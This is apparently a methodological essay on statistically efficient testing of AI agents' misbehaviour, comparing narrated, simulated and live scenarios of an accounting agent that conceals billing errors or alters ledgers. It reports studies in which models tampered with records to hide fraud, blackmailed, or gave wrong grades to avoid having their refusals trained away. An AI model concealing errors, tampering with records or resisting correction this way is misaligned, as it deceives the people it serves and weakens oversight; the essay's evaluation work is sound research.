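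The formula does apply directly to the choice of scenarios. Suppose copies of the accounting agent meet a million billing errors a year and a study covers 10,000 of them. If the agent tends to speak up about the errors that researchers find easy to write about, being in the study is negatively correlated with the rate of silence. A correlation of −0.02 would lower the estimate of the silence rate by 0.02 × √99 × 0.30, or 6 points. Two hundred simulated scenarios drawn from the same 10,000 would on average be wrong by the same amount, no matter how realistic their ledgers were.

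Smaller, better-designed studies can also have large errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official records. In India, a Facebook survey with about 25,000 respondents a week overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 37 points on average. A telephone survey based on random sampling, with about 2,700 respondents a week, was off by 14 points. In a typical week, even the telephone survey was only about as accurate as a perfectly random sample of nine people. Live tests could have a similar problem if the firms that consent to them keep unusually tidy books.

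### When the target is not a rate

A survey that gives a biased estimate of a percentage can still measure changes in that percentage well. Yang and colleagues also examined the American version of the Facebook survey, which had about 250,000 respondents a week. For estimating the share of adults vaccinated, a typical week's data were as informative as 15 random answers. For estimating the change from one week to the next, they were as informative as 10,113, because a bias that stays about the same cancels out when one week's figure is subtracted from the next. Subtraction also reduced the bias in the estimated difference between women and men, though by less. The survey's estimate was about 5 points and the records showed 7, so the bias was not quite the same for both.

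If the gap is constant, the developer can also use a ranking of all 10,000 narrated scenarios to decide where to add safeguards.

If the gap varies, the narrated ranking contains errors, but so does a simulated ranking based on a few runs per scenario. Rates from five simulated runs correlate with the agent's underlying rates at √(0.09/0.122), or about 0.86. Narrated runs take so little compute that the researcher can repeat them until nearly all the noise is gone, so a narrated ranking is more accurate if the underlying narrated and simulated rates correlate at more than 0.86. Jaipersaud and Creager found a lower rank correlation, 0.69, between a compact question and the same question with a story, and neither version required any action. A developer with a list of 200 situations should simulate them all, but if she has 10,000, simulating them all is beyond her budget and an imperfect narrated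 ranking is better than none.

A comparison of two models likewise depends on whether the gap between narrated and real behaviour is the same for both. Suppose model A stays silent in 20% of narrated trials and model B in 30%. If A's rate is 20 points higher in real work and B's is only 5 points higher, A stays silent 40% of the time and B 35%, so B is more honest. When both models run every scenario, $10,000 covers 166 simulated scenarios or about 9,000 narrated ones. Using the variances from the running example and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' rates, the narrated comparison is more accurate if the two gaps differ by less than about 3 points, however large the gaps are. Equal gaps are a strong assumption, though, because greater realism moved different models' behaviour in different directions in Ahlqvist and colleagues' simulations.

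The narrated study's greatest advantage is in showing which features of a situation matter. Suppose half the scenarios mention the owner's complaint about cash. With eight live cases, the complaint would have to change the rate of silence by about 70 percentage points for the researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A change of 14 points is enough with 200 simulated scenarios, and a change of 2 points is enough with 10,000 narrated ones. The narrated study also has over 400 scenarios for each of the 24 combinations in the overbilling grid, so it can show whether the complaint matters only when the sum is large.

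Jaipersaud and Creager used their 252 compact conflicts to test whether the effect of a goal's importance depended on the severity of the harm needed to protect it. Eight cases would be too few to settle this. Allowing for such a dependence raised the share of variation they could explain only from 56% to 59%, so making the goal more important pushed the model towards harm by roughly the same amount whether the harm was mild or severe.

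A narrated study's findings about features may not hold in a more realistic setting, though. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) examined people's judgments of trolley problems, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. Earlier work had found that these judgments depended on the decision-maker's role. When Gold and colleagues moved the problem to a more familiar setting, the effect of the role reversed, although the situation was still hypothetical. A researcher who finds that complaints about cash make the agent less honest in a narrated study should check a few scenarios in the simulation before she advises firms not to mention such concerns to the agent.

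One live case is enough to show that an agent can conceal an error, once the researcher has ruled out an oversight. No number of narrated answers can show this. A single case is enough because the claim isn't about how often the agent conceals errors. Eight live cases in which the agent never stays silent about an error prove much less, because a type of situation that makes up 5% of cases would be absent from all eight about two-thirds of the time.

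### What people say and what they do

Psychologists have found some very large gaps between people's hypothetical and real choices. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 participants £20 each and told them that another person was about to receive a series of painful electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, a participant could spend up to £1 to weaken or cancel the shock. They could keep whatever they didn't spend, multiplied by up to ten. Participants had met the other person, felt a mild sample shock and watched each shock on video. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

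People who only imagined the situation kept an average of £1.53, and 93% would have given up all the money. Those who faced the real choice kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% expected participants to keep less when the shocks were real.

The videos were in fact recordings, and the researchers excluded four people who seriously doubted the set-up. One group also made 20 separate decisions, while the other answered a single question. These differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not all £11 out of £20.

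FeldmanHall and colleagues then tested three more detailed hypothetical versions. One was a longer text, and another took participants through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the most realistic, participants also met the other person and felt the sample shock, but had to imagine the money and the shocks that followed. People kept more money in each successive version, and the amount they kept in the last did not differ significantly from the amount kept in the real one. With only 15 and 20 participants in those two groups, the study could have missed a difference of about £3, but most of the £11 gap had disappeared even though the money and later shocks were imagined.

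The human results suggest that a researcher would gain a lot by moving from a paragraph to a simulation and little by adding a real client, but models may not respond to detail as people do. Detail made people more willing to harm someone for their own benefit, whereas adding a story to Jaipersaud and Creager's compact questions pushed the model strongly towards refusal. The human results are a good reason to test the effect of detail on models, but researchers can't use them to predict which way a model will move.

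*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) found a smaller gap. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, students filled in a questionnaire with several hypothetical dilemmas and came to the laboratory a week or two later. There they saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The five mice would be shocked in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to divert the shock to the single mouse. The machine did not deliver shocks, but the students had no way of knowing that. Of these students, 16% did not press the button, compared with 34% of a group who read a description of the same choice.

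The students' answers to the earlier trolley problems did not predict what they did about the mice. This is weaker evidence against hypothetical questions than it may seem, because the real choice also replaced human victims with mice and death with an electric shock, as Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. Plunkett and Greene (2019) dispute how Bostyn and colleagues interpret their data but agree that hypothetical judgments are no substitute for real decisions.

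*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critical review of research on moral judgment, suggests that people may weigh the options the same way in hypothetical and real settings but be more willing to press the button when the mice are in front of them. If so, hypothetical answers could give the wrong rate of button-pressing and still rank situations correctly, much as if the log-odds had shifted by a constant. The experiment can't confirm this because it included only one real situation, and a ranking needs at least two.

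A later experiment found a closer link between hypothetical answers and real choices. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024) reports that 438 participants faced a choice that involved minor but real physical harm to people. Another version of the paper, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, reports that answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. Each participant chose twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the harm more fairly.

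These studies are good evidence that a described choice can differ greatly from a real one, and that people can be wrong even about the direction of the difference. A researcher's hunch about which way her agent's answers are biased is therefore no substitute for measuring the gap. The sizes of the gaps in humans are of little use to her, because FeldmanHall and colleagues attribute the gap they found to the appeal of real money, which participants could take home. The accounting agent does not get to keep the $600, and any reluctance to tell the client comes from its training and instructions.

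It is also harder to find out what a model believed than what a person believed. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had doubted the shocks were real. They took the answers as honest because people who had kept the money would want to justify doing so. A model has no reputation to protect, and Anthropic's 2026 incidents are a reason to be wary of what models say about whether their surroundings are real.

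In other respects, models are easier to study than people. Bostyn and colleagues had to leave a week or two between the questions and the real choice, and used different people for the described and real versions of the mouse dilemma. A researcher can give the same agent the bare paragraph, the detailed paragraph and the simulated mailbox in separate conversations, and unless she has given it a memory, seeing one version won't affect its response to the next.

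## Splitting one budget across fidelity levels

A researcher can split her budget between levels by running a random sample of her scenarios through the simulation and asking the narrated question about all of them. She can then use the narrated answers to estimate the simulated rate more precisely, and the fidelity gap does not bias the estimate. How much precision she gains depends on whether the scenarios in which the agent often says it would stay silent are also the ones in which it often stays silent in the simulation.

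### Combining the two sets of results

Suppose she writes 1,217 overbilling scenarios as paragraphs and puts each one to the agent ten times. Before reading any answers, she draws 176 of the scenarios at random and builds a mailbox and a ledger for each, with the same client, sum and complaints about cash as in the paragraph. The agent works through each simulation five times. At $1 for a narrated scenario and $50 for a simulated one, this costs about $10,000. She then has 176 paired scenarios and 1,041 in narrated form only.

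She then combines three averages:

estimate = realistic mean + coefficient × (cheap mean over all scenarios − cheap mean over the paired ones)

Suppose the agent stays silent in 53% of the simulated runs. In the narrated trials, it chooses silence 34% of the time in the paired scenarios and 30% across all 1,217. With a coefficient of 0.75, the estimate is 53% + 0.75 × (30% − 34%) = 50%.

The 176 scenarios drawn happen to tempt the agent slightly more than the full set does. Their narrated rate is 4 points higher, so their simulated average is probably too high as well. The coefficient converts this 4-point difference into the difference she should expect in simulated rates.

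The calculation doesn't use the 19-point gap between 53% and 34%. If every narrated rate were 10 points lower, both narrated means would fall by 10 points and their difference would still be −4. Because she drew the pairs at random, that difference averages zero over all possible draws, so adding a multiple of it does not bias the estimate. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization*, prove this for any coefficient fixed in advance and any number of lower-fidelity sources.

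Other kinds of disagreement between the levels don't harm the average either. If simulated rates vary twice as much between scenarios as narrated ones, the coefficient doubles. If the agent is most honest in simulation where it says it would be least honest, the coefficient is negative. If narrated answers are unrelated to behaviour, the best coefficient is zero and her estimate is just the average of her 176 simulations.

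All this depends on drawing the scenarios to simulate at random. If she picks the ones that look most interesting, their mean result on the cheap test will differ from the mean for all scenarios for a reason other than luck. She can choose scenarios by their cheap results, but she then has to weight them accordingly. Losing pairs causes the same problem. The agent may never open the invoice in some simulations, and if she discards those scenarios, the rest are no longer a random sample. Restarting the agent from the point where it finds the error would give her a result for every scenario she drew.

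The method also corrects only for the difference between the narrated answers and the simulation. If the simulated rate is 5 points away from the rate in real work, the combined estimate will be too.

### The best split

Let *n* be the number of paired scenarios, *N* the number of narrated ones including the pairs, *σ*² the variance of the simulated results from one scenario to the next, and *r* the correlation between the two results for the same scenario. The coefficient that gives the most precise estimate is:

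best coefficient = *r* × (standard deviation of realistic results / standard deviation of cheap results)

In the accounting example, the variances are 0.122 for a simulated scenario and 0.106 for a narrated one, so a correlation of 0.7 gives the 0.75 used above. With this coefficient, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = *σ*² × [(1 − *r*²)/*n* + *r*²/*N*]

The first term comes from the part of the agent's simulated behaviour that its narrated answers cannot predict, and only more simulations reduce it. The second comes from the predictable part, and every narrated scenario helps reduce it.

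Now let *w* be the price of a realistic scenario divided by the price of a cheap one, here 50. The study costs *wn* + *N*, counted in cheap scenarios. Multiplying the variance by this cost gives:

*σ*² × [*w*(1 − *r*²) + *r*² + (1 − *r*²) × *N*/*n* + *wr*² × *n*/*N*]

Only the last two terms depend on the split. One grows as she adds narrated scenarios for each simulated one and the other shrinks, so, as with the best number of repeats, their sum is smallest when they are equal:

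cheap scenarios / realistic scenarios = √[*wr*²/(1 − *r*²)]

Putting this back into the variance and dividing by the variance of a study that spends everything on realism gives:

relative variance = (√(1 − *r*²) + √(*r*²/*w*))²

The results for $10,000 are:

| Correlation | Simulated scenarios | Narrated scenarios | Cut in variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none used | 200 | 0 | – | 2.5 points |
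| 0.3 | 191 | 426 | under 1% | 2.5 points |
| 0.5 | 185 | 755 | 12% | 2.3 points |
| 0.7 | 176 | 1,217 | 34% | 2.0 points |
| 0.9 | 155 | 2,260 | 68% | 1.4 points |

At a correlation of 0.7, the split study is as precise as a study of 302 simulated scenarios, which would cost about $15,000. She still spends nearly nine-tenths of her money on simulation, because giving up 24 simulated scenarios pays for a thousand narrated ones.

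At these prices, narrated scenarios are worth buying only if the correlation is above 2√*w*/(*w* + 1), or about 0.28. Below that, the simulations she gives up to pay for them are worth more than the answers she gets.

Cheaper narrated trials would not help much either. If they were free and she ran millions, the term with *N* would vanish, but the other term would keep the variance from falling below 1 − *r*² times what the simulations achieve alone. At a correlation of 0.7, that limit is 51%, so even free narrated trials could only about halve the variance. *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues, 2018) gives the same limit for a cheap source whose average is known exactly.

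The researcher can also use the same pairs to estimate the fidelity gap, which is how far the narrated answers are from the simulated ones, without running a separate study. With 176 pairs and a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the average gap is about 2 points.

She can use the combined estimate to measure differences as well as rates. To find out whether the owner's complaint about cash matters, she would calculate one estimate for the scenarios with a complaint and another for those without, then compare them. If the correlation is 0.7 within each half, the smallest effect she has an 80% chance of detecting falls from about 14 points to 11. Splitting the budget doesn't help someone who wants to see the agent conceal an error at least once, because it leaves her fewer simulations to search.

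### Noisy results weaken the correlation

The correlation in these formulas is the one between the results she actually records, which include chance variation between runs. True differences between scenarios make up only 0.09 of the variance of 0.122 in the simulated results, and 0.09 of the 0.106 in the narrated ones. If the agent's underlying rates at the two levels have a correlation of 0.7, the recorded ones will have a correlation of only:

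0.7 × √[(0.09/0.122) × (0.09/0.106)] ≈ 0.55

The cut in variance then falls from 34% to 17%.

More repeats recover some of the loss. They reduce noise, as they would in a study at a single level, but here they also make the two results for a scenario agree more closely, so the best number of repeats is somewhat higher. Running each narrated scenario 30 times instead of ten raises its cost from $1 to $1.20, and running each simulated one eight times instead of five raises its cost from $50 to $56. With these repeats, and the budget split again in the best way, the variance is 22% below that of the original 200 simulated scenarios. Adding many more repeats would not be worth the money. Running a narrated scenario a hundred times would cost almost twice as much as running it ten times, and most of the remaining noise is in the simulation.

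Assuming a correlation of 0.7 between narrated and simulated rates is optimistic. The nearest published figure, Jaipersaud and Creager's 0.69, comes from comparing two kinds of narrated question. A researcher planning a first study of this kind should probably expect to reduce the variance by a fifth at most.

### From surveys to robots

Engineers use this estimator to combine a detailed computer model of, say, an aircraft wing with simplified ones. Statisticians derived it differently in 2023 and called it *prediction-powered inference*. They start with a few measurements they trust, such as labels from human experts, and a machine-learning model's predictions for many more cases. They average the predictions, then correct that average using the cases that have both a trusted measurement and a prediction. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that survey statisticians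 had been using equivalent formulas for decades.

The original version of prediction-powered inference fixes the coefficient at one, which is simple but can make the estimate worse than one from the realistic results alone. According to *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (Rex and Qian, 2026), this happens whenever the correlation is below half the ratio of the standard deviation of the less realistic results to that of the realistic ones. In the accounting example, that limit is about 0.47. At a correlation of 0.3, the estimate would have 26% more variance than one from the 176 simulated scenarios alone. A later version, PPI++, estimates the coefficient from the pairs.

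Tests of robots closely parallel tests of agents, because a robot can attempt the same task in a simulator and on a real table. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital copy of each. They scored a robot on picking up objects and putting them down, with 60 objects tested in both settings and up to 700 more in simulation only. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. Adding the simulations narrowed the average width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Badithela and colleagues estimate that using simulations to reach this width saved over 25% of the real trials, not counting the resources the simulations required.

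With a second robot controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving over 20%. When Badithela and colleagues left out the one starting position where this controller did poorly, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing. From the other positions, the controller succeeded with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the few remaining differences. An accounting agent that reports nearly every error would pose the same problem.

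These savings are smaller than the formula allows. If simulations were free and the coefficient were optimal, a correlation of 0.72 would make about half of the real trials unnecessary. Badithela and colleagues fixed the coefficient at one and used intervals that hold for any sample size, which probably explains much of the shortfall. They had already reduced noise by averaging 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real starting position, because a single real attempt and a single simulated one would rarely agree.

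*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic result, but it deserves less weight. The paper estimates how often two robot controllers succeed at a delicate grasping task, using three sets of 20 real attempts for each controller. The real success rates had a standard deviation across sets of 11.5 points for one controller and 5.8 for the other. Adding large-scale simulation reduced these to 2.6 and 2.9 points. But the paper's counts for the paired attempts imply correlations of only about 0.3 and 0.5, which should reduce a standard deviation by an eighth at most, even with the best coefficient. Most of the apparent improvement is probably luck, because a standard deviation calculated from three numbers is very unreliable.

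### Cheap and expensive judges

Developers face a similar choice when they grade the answers of language models, since a small model grades cheaply and a large model or a person grades better. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out what share of answers to send to the expensive judge:

share = √[(cheap price/expensive price) × disagreement/(variance of expensive grades − disagreement)]

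Disagreement is the average squared difference between the two grades. If the developer first rescales the cheap grades using the straight line that best predicts the expensive ones, the disagreement is 1 − *r*² times the variance of the expensive grades, and the rule becomes the reciprocal of the one above. For the accounting agent at a correlation of 0.7, it gives one simulated scenario for every 6.9 narrated ones.

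Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rules on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, with a small Gemma model as the cheap judge and ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash as the expensive one. Their best method, which sent a larger share of uncertain cases to the expensive judge, estimated GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of 5 points using about 40% of the budget the expensive judge alone would have needed. The simpler rule, which sent the same share of cases to the expensive judge regardless of uncertainty, saved less but still beat using the expensive judge alone in their experiments.

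Both rules require the developer to know how well the judges agree before she has compared them. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two solutions. They had the expensive judge grade the first 200 cases, which would use up the entire $10,000 at the accounting example's prices. They also tried using figures from comparisons of other models, which produced larger gains.

A researcher could also plan her split using the correlation she measured on last year's agent. This is much safer than reusing last year's fidelity gap, because a wrong correlation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The loss of precision is also small. If she plans for a correlation of 0.7 and the true value is 0.9, her 176 simulated and 1,217 narrated scenarios still cut the variance by 65% compared with simulating everything, close to the best possible 68%. If the true correlation is 0.3, the variance is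 5% higher than if she had simulated everything. Her plan beats simulation alone as long as the correlation is above about 0.38.

Reusing the correction itself is riskier, as a larger study of judges illustrates. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), Landesberg and Narayan compared five configurations of language models on 4,961 user requests, using GPT-5 as a judge that cost 16 times as much as the cheaper one. They had GPT-5 grade a small share of the answers, fitted a curve that predicts its grades from the cheaper judge's, and applied the curve to the rest. They also derived a "Square Root Law" for splitting a budget between grading more answers with the cheaper judge and estimating the curve more accurately.

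With GPT-5 grading 5% of the answers, Landesberg and Narayan put 99% of pairs of configurations in the right order at a fourteenth of the cost of having it grade everything. That saving fits a design in which GPT-5 grades 5% of the answers from only one of the five configurations. Grading everything with GPT-5 would cost 5 × 16 = 80 units, while this design would cost 5 units for the cheap grades plus 0.8 for GPT-5's. If GPT-5 had to grade 5% of the answers from every configuration, the saving would be about ninefold.

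The correction learned from one configuration suited three of the other four, but it overrated one that Landesberg and Narayan had deliberately made unhelpful. They detected this with a small sample of expensive grades for each configuration. Someone comparing two accounting agents should therefore give each agent its own simulated pairs. A correction learned from the first would bring back the fidelity gap if the second agent's actions differ more from what it says.

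In 50 repetitions of the study, the usual 95% intervals around the cheap judge's uncorrected averages never contained the true value. After the averages were corrected and the intervals included the correction's own uncertainty, about 95% of the intervals contained it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also cite a less optimistic paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), who warn in their title that a language model used as a judge "won't beat twice the data". Doubling the data halves the variance, and matching that requires a correlation of about 0.71 when cheap results are free. The warning concerns models that grade other models' answers. In a narrated choice the agent describes its own behaviour, so the correlation could in principle reach 0.9. The limit is more relevant to the language model that reads the simulation transcripts. If the researcher has a model read most transcripts and a person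 read a sample, she is combining a judge with trusted labels, and she should not count on the model to replace more than about half of the human reading.

### Too few pairs

The researcher also has to estimate the coefficient, and the pairs are the only data that can tell her what it should be. Mani and colleagues calculated what this costs. When both sets of results follow a bell curve and cheap results are unlimited, an estimated coefficient improves on the realistic results alone only if:

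correlation > 1/√(*n* − 2)

With 176 pairs, the limit is 0.08, which is small enough to ignore, but with 20 pairs it rises to 0.24. Even if the low-fidelity results are pure noise, the estimated coefficient will rarely be exactly zero, so using them adds a little variance.

Having few pairs also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The usual formula for the confidence interval treats the coefficient as known, but the coefficient was chosen to fit the results, so the interval is always narrower than the one from realistic results alone. Mani and colleagues checked this on a set of protein data in which predictions and measurements had a correlation of 0.81. With 20 measurements, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

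A remedy is to divide the pairs into two halves, estimate the coefficient in each half, apply it to the other half, and average the two results. This removes the bias from using the same pairs twice, and in Mani and colleagues' tests the intervals were as reliable as ordinary ones. But each coefficient is estimated from half as many pairs, so the correlation has to exceed 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), which is still only 0.11 for 176 pairs.

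A pilot study is too small to determine the best split in advance. If the researcher runs 20 scenarios at both levels, for $1,020, and finds a correlation of 0.55, the 95% interval extends from about 0.15 to 0.80. If the true correlation is near 0.15, she should simulate everything, but if it is near 0.80, splitting the budget could cut the variance by half. Since a moderately wrong split loses little precision, she can start with the pilot's correlation, keep the 20 pairs as part of the main study, and check the correlation again when she has 50 or 100.

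### Adding live enactments

Splitting the budget seems to help live scenarios most, because one of them costs as much as 1,250 narrated ones. $10,000 would pay for either eight live scenarios or seven live and 1,250 narrated ones. If the correlation between narrated and live results were 0.7 and the researcher knew the right coefficient, the second option would cut the variance by 41%.

But she would have to estimate the coefficient from seven pairs, and by Mani and colleagues' formula that shrinks the cut to about 13%. Seven pairs are too few to divide into halves. Even with eight pairs divided this way, the correlation would have to exceed 0.71 before the narrated answers helped at all. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formulas assume bell-shaped data and silence rates from five runs are distributed quite differently. She could instead fix the coefficient in advance, perhaps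 at the value she found between narrated and simulated results. The estimate would remain unbiased, but it could be less precise than the live results alone if that value were badly wrong.

Simulated scenarios may pair better with live ones than paragraphs do, since their results probably correlate more strongly with live results. A simulated scenario costs $50 and a live one $1,250, a ratio of 25, and for a correlation of 0.7 the best split is 6.7 live scenarios and 33 simulated ones. The number of live scenarios has to be whole, and Rex and Qian warn that rounding down can waste much of the gain when each expensive run takes up a large part of the budget. Six live and 32 simulated scenarios would leave $900 unspent and cut the variance by 20%, while seven live and 25 simulated ones would use the whole budget and cut it by 26%. With numbers this small, the researcher can calculate the variance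 for each split she can afford and pick the best.

She could also use all three levels. Peherstorfer and colleagues extend the formula to several lower-fidelity sources, each covering all the scenarios of the level above it and more. Suppose live results have a correlation of 0.7 with simulated results and 0.5 with narrated ones. The best split is then about 7 live, 24 simulated and 171 narrated scenarios, which reduces the variance by 32%, compared with 27% for the best split using only live and simulated scenarios. Gorodetsky and colleagues prove that, in this kind of nested design, adding more lower-fidelity levels can never reduce the variance beyond the limit set by the best single one, which is 49% here. They also describe designs that are not bound by this limit because they use each lower-fidelity source to correct the live results directly.

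### How value tests have divided their scenarios

Some published value tests could already support a combined estimate. Jaipersaud and Creager tested their model on 252 conflicts as compact questions and wrote stories for 94 of them. If those 94 were a random sample and the correlation were 0.69, the compact answers to the other 158 could reduce the variance of the estimated average rate with stories by about 30% at no extra cost. At that correlation, 94 out of 252 is the best split if a conflict with a story costs about eight times as much as a compact one. The mailbox versions are harder to combine because many conflicts ended without a choice and many of the remaining rates were zero.

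Slama and colleagues ran their agentic tasks only for the entities at the two ends of each model's ranking. Choosing extremes gives the best chance of detecting whether preferences affect a model's work at all. However, no weighting of the results can give an average over all 72 entities, because the 62 in the middle had no chance of being selected. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study replaced its simulated desktop with text prompts. Running both versions on a random sample of scenarios would have shown how far the results differed, but the study's main comparison used a single scenario, which can provide only one pair of results per model.

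## Screening many scenarios cheaply and re-running some of them

A random draw of scenarios works well for an action as common as staying silent, but it produces few examples of rarer actions. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the accounting agent would also alter the ledger to hide the double billing. If it does so in fewer than one case in ten, most of the simulations she pays for will show an untouched ledger. She can find more cases by first asking the narrated question about many scenarios and using the answers to choose which to simulate.

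### Flagging, re-running and weighting

She starts with 1,000 narrated scenarios, each run ten times, for $1,000. She flags the 100 scenarios in which the agent chooses to alter the ledger at least once, leaving 900 unflagged. She then draws 90 at random from each group, builds a mailbox and a ledger for each of the 180, and runs the agent through each simulation five times, for $9,000. Only these new runs count towards the results.

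| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Narrated scenarios | 100 | 900 |
| Scenarios simulated | 90 | 90 |
| Chance of selection | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ledger altered in simulation | 50% | 5% |

The plain average over the 180 simulated scenarios is 27.5%. That is nearly three times too high, because half of the simulations come from a group that makes up a tenth of the list. To correct this, she divides each scenario's result by its chance of selection:

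overall rate = sum of (simulated rate / chance of selection) / number of narrated scenarios

The flagged scenarios add 90 × 0.50/0.9 = 50 to the sum and the unflagged ones add 90 × 0.05/0.1 = 45, so the overall rate is 95/1,000, or 9.5%. If she had re-run only the flagged scenarios, she would have missed the unflagged group's 47% share of that rate, and she could not have detected the omission from her results.

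The weights work for any selection chances above zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same division, but their method also keeps the cheap result for every case and applies the weight only to the difference between the expensive result and the cheap one. They show that the best chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference, up to a maximum of one. A researcher should therefore simulate more of the scenarios where she expects the narrated answer to be wrong, which may not be the scenarios where that answer is alarming.

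Screening doesn't always make the overall rate more precise. In the least favourable case, where the agent either always or never alters the ledger in a given scenario, the 9.5% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.1 if she spent the whole $10,000 on 200 randomly chosen simulations. The even split mainly gives her more cases to study, about 250 runs with an altered ledger instead of 95. If she cared only about the rate, she would do better to simulate 37 flagged and 143 unflagged scenarios, which would cut the standard error to 1.9 points but yield only about 130 such runs.

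### Scenarios that look safe until the agent acts

The 5% rate in the unflagged group is the only evidence in this study that screening by narrated answers missed anything. Jaipersaud and Creager's model took harmful actions more often when it had to respond with a tool call than when it answered in free text, so a screen based on written answers can miss dangerous scenarios.

The estimate is also most sensitive to individual results in the unflagged group, where each simulated scenario stands for ten. One more scenario there in which the agent always alters the ledger would raise the overall rate by one percentage point. Even if the agent left the ledger alone in all 90, the researcher could be 95% confident only that it would tamper in no more than 3.3% of the group, or about 29 of the 900 scenarios.

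A low simulated rate may also mean that few runs reached the decision, as in Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox. If the agent notices the double billing in only 16% of the unflagged runs, a tampering rate of 5% means that it altered the ledger in about 31% of the runs in which it noticed. A more attentive version of the agent could tamper much more often, so the researcher should record how often the agent noticed the double billing and how often it tampered, for each group.

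### Rates inflated by selection

Some scenarios are flagged by chance. If the agent had the same 1% chance of choosing to alter the ledger in every narrated run, about 96 of the 1,000 scenarios would produce that choice at least once in ten runs. The average rate in those 96 would be 10.5%, because scenarios where the agent never made that choice are left out. In ten new runs of each, the average would fall to about 1%.

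This is why the researcher cannot reuse the screening runs as results. They also make a poor baseline for measuring the fidelity gap. Suppose the agent chose tampering in 35% of the narrated screening runs of the flagged scenarios and altered the ledger in 50% of the simulated runs, an apparent gap of 15 points. She could run all 100 flagged scenarios ten more times in narrated form for $10. If the agent chose tampering in 25% of those new runs, she would know that luck had inflated the first figure by 10 points and that the gap was really 25 points.

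The same problem arises if she picks out the worst of the flagged scenarios. Even if the agent had a 50% chance of altering the ledger in each run of every flagged scenario, about three of the 90 would show tampering in all five runs. She should run those three again before calling them the most dangerous.

Re-running the selected scenarios removes the effect of chance in the first runs, but it doesn't correct for how the scenarios were chosen. Lynch and colleagues found their scenarios by searching, so the probability of selecting each one is unknown, and no weighting could turn their results into a rate for ordinary use.

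### Screening with one model and testing several

Comparing agents only on scenarios flagged by one agent's answers is unfair to that agent. Suppose agents A and B each tamper with the ledger in 9.5% of all scenarios, and a researcher uses A's narrated answers as the screen. In the flagged scenarios A tampers 50% of the time and B only 20%, because B tends to tamper in other scenarios. A therefore looks two and a half times as bad in the flagged group. In the unflagged group B has the higher rate, 8.3% against 5%, and the two agents tie once the researcher weights the two groups by size. She could also screen with B's answers to see whether the ranking in the flagged group reverses.

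Lynch and colleagues' grading experiment has this problem, because in all 18 transcripts a Claude model refuses an instruction on ethical grounds. When told that the correct grade would be used to train such refusals away, five Claude models gave the wrong grade in 62 to 86% of gradings, while models from four other developers did so in 1 to 14%. Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to agree with and didn't search as hard for cases that other models might care about. They therefore rely on how each model's grades changed with the stated consequence, and warn against using the results to rank developers.

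### What a clean record rules out

In their fraud scenario, the same researchers counted how often a model created or changed a company record in a way that could hide evidence against the founder, which is close to altering the ledger. DeepSeek V4 did this in 20 runs out of 20 and GPT-5.4 in 17, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

A count of zero in 20 is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model tampers with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

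one-sided 95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

If a model never misbehaves in 20 runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehavior is 14%. Pooling several models' results can hide this. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, ten models were run 20 times each, and none secretly changed the experiment it was running. The upper bound on their average rate is 1.5%, but one model could still have a rate near 14% if the others were close to zero.

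The same formula shows how many runs a researcher needs for a 95% chance of seeing a rare action at least once:

| True rate in the scenario | Runs needed | Cost of simulated runs | Cost of narrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $58 | $0.29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $598 | $2.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $5,990 | $30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $59,912 | $300 |

These prices are for repeated runs of a single scenario. If the agent alters the ledger in one scenario out of a thousand and never in the rest, repeating one scenario will almost certainly miss this. Running 2,995 different scenarios once each instead would cost $125,790. The rates in the lower rows still matter to a company whose agents meet a million billing errors a year, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a thousand altered ledgers.

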